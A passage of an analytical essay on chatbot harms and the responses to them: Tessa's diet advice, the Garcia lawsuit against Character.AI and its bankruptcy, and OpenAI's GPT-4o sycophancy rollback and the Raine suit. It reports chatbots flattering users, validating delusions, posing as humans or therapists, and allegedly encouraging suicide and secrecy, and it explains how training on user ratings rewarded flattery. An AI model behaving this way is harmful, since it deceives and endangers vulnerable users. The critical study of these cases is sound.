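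The dispute over Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, was about who had changed the product. Tessa had given weight-loss advice to people who tried it. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, took it offline in May 2023, less than a week after announcing plans to replace its helpline staff with the chatbot (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). According to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, NEDA at first said that "bad actors" had tricked the chatbot and that its arrangement with the supplier, Cass, left no room for generative AI.

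Cass's founder disagreed, telling NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2023), that the company had added a generative question-and-answer feature as part of a "systems upgrade" and that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA replied that nobody had told it about the change, which it would not have approved. The "bad actors" explanation is weak whichever of them is right. A program that can only choose among replies written by experts can't be tricked into composing diet advice, so the testers' questions could do damage only because someone had enabled Tessa to write its own answers. NEDA withdrew the chatbot without any court or regulator ordering it to.

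### Sewell Setzer and his mother's lawsuit

Character.AI became the first chatbot company to face a major lawsuit over a user's death. On its app, people talk to "Characters" that imitate fictional figures, celebrities or professionals, and can create their own. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company, Character Technologies, after leaving Google in 2021. By March 2023 investors valued it at more than a billion dollars, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026). The company said the app was safe for users aged 13 and over.

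Most public information about Sewell Setzer III's use of Character.AI comes from his mother, Megan Garcia, whose allegations Judge Anne Conway summarised in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). Garcia alleged that her son started using the app in April 2023, aged 14, and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mainly to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He spent more time alone in his bedroom and left his school basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, but did not know about Character.AI and suspected social media.

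His parents confiscated his phone on 23 February 2024. He found it five days later and told a Character based on Daenerys Targaryen that he could come home to her right away. The Character urged him to do so. He died by suicide soon afterwards.

The last exchange leaves the cause of his death unclear. The Character's reply doesn't mention dying, so a defendant could argue that the software was continuing a romantic story in which "home" had its ordinary meaning. But Garcia alleged that Characters had talked to him about suicide before, which would have been a reason for the product to end the story. The diagnosis is ambiguous too. A supporter of the amplifier frame could call it a vulnerability that the app made worse, while Garcia alleged that the app caused his problems. His decline began after he started using it, but adolescents can become ill for many reasons.

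Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project call the suicide the "predictable result" of the defendants' conduct, a phrase that also appears in the Raines' complaint against OpenAI. Garcia alleged design defects and a failure to warn. She also accused the company of deception, because many Characters insisted they were real people and some presented themselves as licensed therapists.

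According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, Character.AI announced safety changes the same day, including measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with Characters. The company can hardly have designed these in a day, so it must have started work on them before Garcia filed. Expecting a lawsuit or bad publicity may still have influenced the timing of the announcement.

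### The free-speech defence and the May 2025 ruling

The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims and that Character.AI was not a product. They did not rely on Section 230, which protects online services from liability for content supplied by other people.

In its free-speech argument, the company said it was defending its users' right to receive what the Characters wrote. People have a constitutional right to receive speech, although a chatbot has no constitutional rights itself. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right, and compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers.

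The company then had to show that the output was speech at all. It compared Characters to figures in video games and to people on social media, since courts protect both games and social media. Conway replied that a resemblance was not enough and that the defendants had to explain *how* the output was similar. The Supreme Court protects video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. The defendants, she wrote, "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system that generates a chatbot's text.)

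Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 case about social media moderation. Barrett reasoned that when a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular view, the algorithm carries out an expressive choice that people made. She asked whether the same is true when a company leaves it to an AI model to determine what counts as hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation and said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage".

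FIRE, an American free-speech group, calls this analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The objection has some force, because people at the company chose the training data and decided how Characters should behave, and readers find meaning in the text whatever produced it. But Conway found only that the defendants had not yet made that argument, which left them free to make it later.

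Garcia's strict liability claims could succeed only if the Character.AI app was a product. Courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products. They rejected such claims over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*, where families blamed the content for a death. But a Florida court had accepted that an app was a product in a case against the ride-hailing company Lyft. The plaintiff said the app had distracted a driver, who then hit him. His complaint was about how the app worked, not about any idea in it.

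Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaint. Some of Garcia's allegations concerned content, such as the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. Others concerned design:

- the app did not confirm users' ages
- it had no proper way to report problems
- users could not exclude indecent content
- the company had programmed Characters with human mannerisms, such as stuttering and typing "Uhm"

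Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. She acknowledged that the conversations may have done the harm, but wrote that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

That sentence connects design to content through but-for causation. The connection is strongest for the missing age check, since a working one might have kept a 14-year-old away from the Characters, whatever they wrote. It is weaker for the mannerisms, because a company can add an age check or a reporting button without deciding what a chatbot may say, but has to change a Character's words to stop it from stuttering or claiming to be human. A defendant at trial could therefore have argued that some of the alleged design-defect claims were really complaints about expression. The Lyft case did not raise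 this difficulty, because a distracting app endangers a driver regardless of its message.

Conway also allowed the negligence claims to proceed. Florida law does not usually hold one person responsible for preventing another's suicide unless they have custody of that person, as a hospital might. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of her son. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that standard. This gave plaintiffs a way to proceed despite the objection that a suicide is solely the act of the person who dies.

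Google remained in the case too. Garcia alleged that the technology behind Character.AI came from Google, which had refused to release an earlier chatbot model in 2021 on safety grounds, and that the app depended on Google's computing services. Conway accepted that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as a component maker and for aiding Character Technologies. She dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was directed at the boy, not his mother.

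A judge who decides a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law could provide a remedy. Conway therefore did not find that the app was defective, that the company was careless or that Character.AI caused the death. She also left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Her ruling did not bind other courts, which considered again in 2026 whether such apps are products. The defendants could not count on an early appeal, because federal courts do not automatically allow one at this stage.

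In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits, but said that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". He also thought such suits might eventually "extinguish the AI industry".

### From content filters to an age limit

The safety measures Character.AI introduced in late 2024 mostly changed what users saw. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that the company promised a separate model with stricter guidelines for under-18s, better detection of messages that broke its rules, a clearer disclaimer that Characters are not real, and a notice after an hour of chatting. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that a link to a suicide prevention line would appear when a conversation touched on self-harm. Parents would later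 be able to see how long their children used the app and which Characters they talked to most.

Under these measures, a teenager could still spend months in a private relationship with a Character, as long as the filters caught the worst messages and the teenager dismissed the notices.

The filters did not reliably remove harmful material. Shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism found many Characters devoted to suicide, as Dupré recounts. Some had descriptions that promised expertise in "suicide prevention" but drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. One discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line. In September 2025 two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation on accounts registered to children. The following month the Bureau of Investigative Journalism described a Character modelled on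 the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter who had said she was a child. The Character had logged more than 3,000 conversations, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025). None of these tests measured how often ordinary teenagers encountered such material.

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. They could still make videos and stories with Characters. The company also introduced an "age-assurance" system to sort users by age.

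The company's statement said that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Better filters could not resolve that concern. The company attributed it to others and did not say that open-ended chat had harmed anyone. The American Bazaar quoted the company as calling the change "the right thing to do" in light of the questions people had raised. The company could therefore remove the feature without conceding the plaintiffs' case.

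The two sets of measures roughly follow Conway's distinction. Filters deal with the ideas expressed in an app, while an age limit changes the app itself. Garcia had alleged that the lack of age checks was one of the app's defects. The ruling may have contributed to the ban, but there were other pressures too. The Federal Trade Commission was questioning seven companies about chatbots and children, and two Texas families had sued over other alleged harms. The same week, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

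Plaintiffs' lawyers disagreed about how much Character.AI had conceded with its age limit. Matthew Bergman, who represents several families, told Bloomberg Government (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025) that he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project called the limit a good first step, but objected that the features that create emotional dependence remained for adults. She also worried about teenagers who would suddenly lose a character they depended on. Kathleen Farley, an industry lawyer, compared the limit to voluntary film and video-game ratings and described it as a company exercising its right to choose its audience.

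Jain's first objection shows a limit of the remedy. If the product is dangerous because it encourages dependence, turning 18 does not make a user safe. An age limit makes more sense if the danger lies mainly in young users' vulnerability, which is an amplifier account. The company had changed who could use open-ended chat but had not said it would change how the chat worked for adults.

Garcia called the age checks "meaningless" unless the company explained how they would work, and ParentsTogether also complained that enforcement was unclear. There is little independent evidence on whether the limit held. In December 2025, less than two weeks after the deadline, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* found it easy to lie about one's age and reach the adult version, which still offered open-ended chat. When the journalists wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared,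 but they could close it and carry on. This one informal test showed that a determined teenager could get around the limit, but it did not measure how many did.

The company's account records don't show how many teenagers evaded the age limit either. According to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026), in October 2026 a coalition of attorneys general counted 2.1 million US accounts whose users had declared themselves under 18. That is about a tenth of the 21 million US accounts the states say the company held. The count includes teenagers who told the truth and omits those who claimed to be adults. An outside audit could compare declared ages with other evidence of age, or send testers back at intervals, but no such study of Character.AI has been published.

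### Settlement, bankruptcy and sale

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. Neither company admitted liability, and the terms were not made public. The court dismissed Garcia's case that October (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). No jury considered whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell Setzer's death, and Character.AI made no public promise to Garcia to keep its under-18 restrictions. The families avoided the risk and strain of a trial, but other parents and lawmakers lost a chance to see the evidence tested. Defendants commonly settle such cases, for many reasons, so the settlements do not prove that the companies thought they were at fault.

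Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It did not say how much each had contributed, or how much business it had lost by excluding teenagers from its main feature. It still had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company's explanation does not establish that they did.

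The bankruptcy shifted the argument from the harm caused by conversations to their ownership. Character.AI had to raise money for its creditors, and its valuable assets included its models, its brand and its users' chats. State attorneys general, eventually 42 of them, objected to the sale. In a filing, they cited a Character that posed as a therapist and promised a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me". The deception they alleged concerned privacy rather than safety.

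The states wanted the court to exclude sensitive data from the sale, along with the models trained on it. They pointed to earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Jones supports that approach, arguing that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has learned from them. Jones also says it is still unclear whether the company used Sewell Setzer's conversations for training. Destroying the models would be a much more drastic remedy than anything the settlements are known to contain. It would rest on how the company obtained its data, so, as with Replika, nobody would have to prove that a chatbot had injured a user.

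The states did win some scrutiny of the sale. In *Keeping Kids Safe*, Nguyen (2026) announced on behalf of Oregon's attorney general that an independent privacy ombudsman had been appointed in the bankruptcy in November. The opening bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed one day before its bid. The judge made Character.AI disclose the bidder's backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Shortly before the auction, Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the $10 million opening deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

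Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, includes a concession that was not in the opening deal, under which the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or the associated data. Adults' accounts and chat histories will transfer so that those users can keep using the service.

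Leaving out those accounts protects the chats of users who gave their real age, but it does not guarantee that the ban on open-ended chat will continue. The announcement describes the buyer as "committed to maintaining" Character.AI's safety standards but sets out no binding duty to keep the ban. The chats of teenagers who registered as adults may transfer with everyone else's, and teenagers who lose an account could open another with a false date of birth. The new state laws on companion chatbots would apply to any owner, but the ban began as Character.AI's own policy, and a new owner could drop it.

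By the time of the auction, the ban had been in place for a year, long enough to meet the first condition for a durable safety improvement. Nobody outside the company had shown that the ban reduced harm, and its future depended on a buyer that had no record of running a chatbot. The bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expected to complete the sale at the end of the month.

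## The GPT-4o rollback and the language of amplification, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, six months before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to teenagers, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update days after releasing it. The update to GPT-4o, the default model for most users since May 2024, had made the chatbot excessively eager to please. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that ChatGPT told a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the plan "has potential". No court or regulator had ordered OpenAI to act, and nobody had yet publicly linked a death to the model.

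OpenAI first treated the episode as a fault of tone. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on the night of 29 April, attributed it to changes in the model's "default personality". It said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Among other remedies, it promised to let users choose from several personalities. Offering that choice makes sense if flattery is a matter of taste, but less so if flattery endangers some users, because those most drawn to it may choose the most flattering option.

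VentureBeat (2025) gave a more serious description at the time, reporting that the chatbot had been "supporting outright delusions and destructive ideas". But even well-informed readers mostly saw a software fault. The programmer Simon Willison had found OpenAI's first explanation thin. Willison (2025) compared the longer one, published on 2 May, to "a good outage postmortem", except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

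### How user ratings shaped the update

The longer explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains an update. Engineers start with a base model and train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight engineers give each signal shapes how the model behaves.

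The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the frank reply wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If user ratings make up 40% of the total, the result changes:

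- frank reply: (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.68
- flattering reply: (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.72

Training now favours flattery, although the main signal still prefers frankness and nobody set out to reward flattery.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

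The update then passed most of the checks before release. It generally did well in offline evaluations, in which a model answers prepared sets of questions. None of the tests OpenAI required before launch specifically measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, already discouraged it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. That focus on malicious users fits the neutral-tool frame, and a chatbot can pass such tests and still flatter a well-meaning but unstable person.

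OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it liked it, but the test was badly suited to finding the problem because it measured much the same kind of approval that had distorted the training.

The only warning came from OpenAI's own experts, who talk to each model before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the new version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

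Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, had stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, although the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Both accounts could be accurate if the team never formally objected.

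OpenAI may not have knowingly chosen usage over safety. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that developers often meet models that seem odd and can't tell whether the fault is real, so it seems risky to overrule a large set of good scores because of a feeling. But OpenAI had less excuse for lacking a proper measurement of sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

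OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also promised to change how it approved updates. It would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. It would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it would treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good, which would have allowed it to stop HH.

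### What the rollback restored

GG, the version OpenAI restored, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Altman admitted on X that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not return to an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. It described GG as "more balanced", which it was compared with HH.

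Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so the update it later withdrew cannot have contributed to his death. GG was ChatGPT's default version when he died, and the rollback restored it at the end of the month. His parents trace the danger to the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, which they allege was rushed.

The rollback did not stop reports of delusions either. OpenAI had already withdrawn HH by May, when Eugene Torres, a New York accountant, asked ChatGPT about the theory that people live in a computer simulation. He had previously used it for spreadsheets and legal advice. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, relays his claim that the chatbot distorted his sense of reality and almost killed him.

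### From a fault of tone to amplification

OpenAI said more about the danger in its longer explanation than it had in April. It wrote that the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". It acknowledged that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It also said that many more people were seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT than a year earlier, and that this had not been "a primary focus".

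As reports of delusions multiplied that summer, OpenAI's public wording became more cautious. Landymore's *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users* reports that the company sent news outlets the same statement for over a month, regardless of the case. In it, OpenAI said that ChatGPT could feel more personal than earlier technologies, "especially for vulnerable individuals", and that it was working to understand and reduce ways the chatbot "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior".

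In this statement, OpenAI itself used the amplifier frame. It conceded that ChatGPT's replies could make someone worse, so it did not treat the chatbot as a neutral tool, and it accepted that reducing the risk was part of its job. But it said only that the replies "might" do this, not that they ever had. The word "existing" implies that the trouble began with the user, which leaves out anyone whose delusions began during a conversation with the chatbot. "Unintentionally" presents the harm as inadvertent, in Deborah Stone's terms. The statement also didn't mention the training decisions that OpenAI had described in May.

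The May wording was subtly different, because a chatbot that is "urging impulsive actions" may be giving a person an idea, not strengthening one the person already had. In May, OpenAI was describing a single faulty update, but by summer it was responding to reports about people who had lost their jobs, their freedom or their lives. Fear of lawsuits may have made it more careful, and it may also have been unsure what was true. In October, the technology newsletter Platformer still called it an open question to what extent chatbots trigger or worsen such conditions.

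Some former OpenAI employees disputed the suggestion that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI researchers debated whether to let the companion app Replika use the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her remark does not contradict the word "unintentionally", since an outcome can be both foreseen and unintended, but it does make the word a weaker excuse.

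OpenAI conceded more on 4 August. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it acknowledged what it called rare instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". This was a real admission because it named a particular model and a particular failing, but it described that failing as an omission. Many of the press reports were about chatbots supplying or endorsing delusions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, for example, ChatGPT told the New York accountant that he was living in a simulated reality. Better recognition is only part of the remedy in such cases.

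The changes OpenAI announced that day mostly followed from the amplifier frame. It was developing tools to detect distress and forming a group of outside advisers, and it had worked with more than 90 physicians on ways to evaluate long conversations. ChatGPT would also remind people to take breaks during long sessions. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) said the changes OpenAI had suggested would make ChatGPT "significantly less dangerous", though OpenAI never said that ChatGPT had been dangerous.

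The idea of break reminders was already months old. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had studied ChatGPT's emotional effects and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this does not show which caused which. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that safety researchers suggested nudging people to pause, but some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. The proposal lapsed until reports of severe cases led the company to revive it.

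Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, used the company's own measures to examine a long delusional exchange between ChatGPT and a user named Brooks. He concluded that more than 80% of the chatbot's messages should have triggered warnings for excessive validation, unwavering agreement and telling the user he was unique, according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025). A single conversation can't show how common the problem was, but the result suggests that OpenAI could have detected it in this case.

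Later in August, OpenAI gave an example of reinforcement. Someone who has not slept for two nights might enthusiastically tell ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. If the chatbot responds with curiosity, it "could subtly reinforce" the belief. The company was working on an update that would bring such a user back to reality. The example suits the amplifier frame unusually well, because the delusion comes first and the chatbot only fails to challenge it.

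The frame also affects how large the problem seems. Altman wrote that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. The two claims aren't directly comparable, because most people prone to delusions will never have a crisis while using a chatbot. But a company that thinks of vulnerable users as a tiny group will probably build special protections for them, while the case for changing the product for everybody is stronger if the group may include one person in ten.

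### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default for everybody in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was less validating and more willing to challenge delusional thinking. OpenAI presented the launch mainly as technical progress. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the protest that followed, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy in the demonstration.

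Thousands of people objected within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that August. In about 27% of the posts, the writers expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in about 13% they said they depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Many people were also angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters thought rather than how ChatGPT users felt in general.

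Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours and brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. In April, OpenAI had removed flattery that users complained about. In August, other users complained that the replacement was cold, and OpenAI restored a model that it had publicly criticised three days before the launch. Both times it responded to customers faster than any court could have acted, but the second response partly undid a safety improvement.

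The following month OpenAI tried a compromise. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to a different model when a conversation turned to "sensitive and emotional topics", whichever model the user had chosen. Under the amplifier framing, this is close to an ideal remedy, since people could keep the warm model for ordinary conversation while a more cautious one took over in risky moments, though it depends on the system recognising those moments. The switching also angered people who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations in particular, and Wu records it as one of the disputes that kept the protest going.

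By mid-October Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again. He wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could soon choose personalities such as "friendly" and "quirky". The same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

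OpenAI replied that it aimed for "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company built ChatGPT to help people reach their goals and watched whether they returned because this showed the product was "useful enough to come back to". The argument is reasonable for most software, but a person who has grown dependent on a chatbot also comes back every day. A count of return visits, a measure by which HH had done well, can't distinguish dependence from usefulness.

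On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure somewhat understates the demand, because only people who paid at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people.

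The announcement did not mention safety as a reason. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials had privately said they were dropping GPT-4o partly because the company had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, republished the Journal's investigation. The private and public reasons are compatible, but several families were suing over GPT-4o by then, and a public statement that OpenAI could not make the model safe enough would have helped their cases.

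A member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" had been blunter in November 2025, calling GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoping it would die soon. The post, since deleted, expressed a personal opinion, not company policy.

Users protested again, partly because they found the newer models colder, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Some said that GPT-4o had saved them. In a Journal passage quoted by OODA Loop, a user named Estrella credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. He also spoke of thousands of people "screaming, 'I'm alive today because of this model'". Nobody has counted such cases, and people who feel this way are the most likely to speak up. But if even some of them are right, the model also prevented harm, which complicates any estimate of its overall effect.

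This time OpenAI did not relent. By Wu's count, GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still build products with it. Four days after the retirement, the company withdrew the developer version that had tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o but left older fixed versions in place, so other companies could still offer a version of the model to their users.

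### Restoring a model or changing how to make one

One advantage of a rollback is that engineers know roughly how the old version behaves, because millions of people have already used it. They can also restore it in a day. But they restore its faults as well, and the next model comes from the same training process unless someone changes that too. The model restored in April was the default for little more than three months before GPT-5 replaced it.

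A lasting change therefore has to affect how later models are trained or approved. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it had "changed how we use feedback", but gave little detail. The thumbs signal was also only one way in which users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o. Much of the model's popularity came from training on comparisons, collected millions of times a day, in which ChatGPT showed people two replies and recorded which they preferred. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal that this approach was called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO, according to an extract posted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions trained heavily in this way barely improved on tests of science or reasoning. Removing the faulty thumbs signal therefore did not change the comparison training, which had also taught the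 model to please people.

In October 2025 OpenAI revised the Model Spec so that models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future releases. According to Search Engine Journal, the company called the new behaviour around emotional reliance an expectation for later models, not an experiment. Unlike a rollback, a rule of this kind can still apply after a model is replaced. In 2026 OpenAI reported that it had tested newer safeguards on several models to check that they would keep working as models changed.

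Some early outside evidence suggested that GPT-5 was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found it better at detecting mental health problems. But it could not detect harmful patterns over longer conversations, where many of the reported crises had developed. Wong said OpenAI had "made meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations. The MIT laboratory that had worked on the earlier study also found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

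It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its most important promise, to stop a launch on a tester's judgment even when users like the new version. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see how the company weighed objections before release. The promise was voluntary, and the Code Orange memo shows that the pressure to attract users had not gone away. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy in June 2026. Those records may show whether the company's testers have overruled a favourable A/B test since April 2025.

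## The Raine lawsuit and the misuse defence, 2025 to 2026

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. Less than three weeks earlier, the company had removed GPT-4o and then restored it for paying users. Bloomberg Law described the suit as the first of its kind against OpenAI. The parents learned how Adam had been using ChatGPT only when they searched his devices after he died. Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the extracts they chose.

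By their account, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was telling it he felt lonely and numb. In December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming, and ChatGPT replied that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". Raine and Raine allege that over the following months ChatGPT discussed methods, presented itself as the only confidant who understood him and offered to help write a suicide note. They also allege that when he wanted his family to find a sign of his plan and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep the sign hidden. He died on 11 April 2025.

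### The alleged design defects

Like Megan Garcia in her case against Character.AI, the Raines had to connect these conversations to the product's design. They named five features of GPT-4o that they say OpenAI built to make users dependent. One was memory, which was on by default and let the chatbot use what Adam had told it in earlier conversations. The others were sycophancy, human-like expressions of empathy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability.

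The Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry, helped to publicise this account. Its *Litigation Case Study* says it advised the family's lawyers and "drove vital messaging" about sycophancy, memory and the other features. The group's involvement has no bearing on whether the allegations are true.

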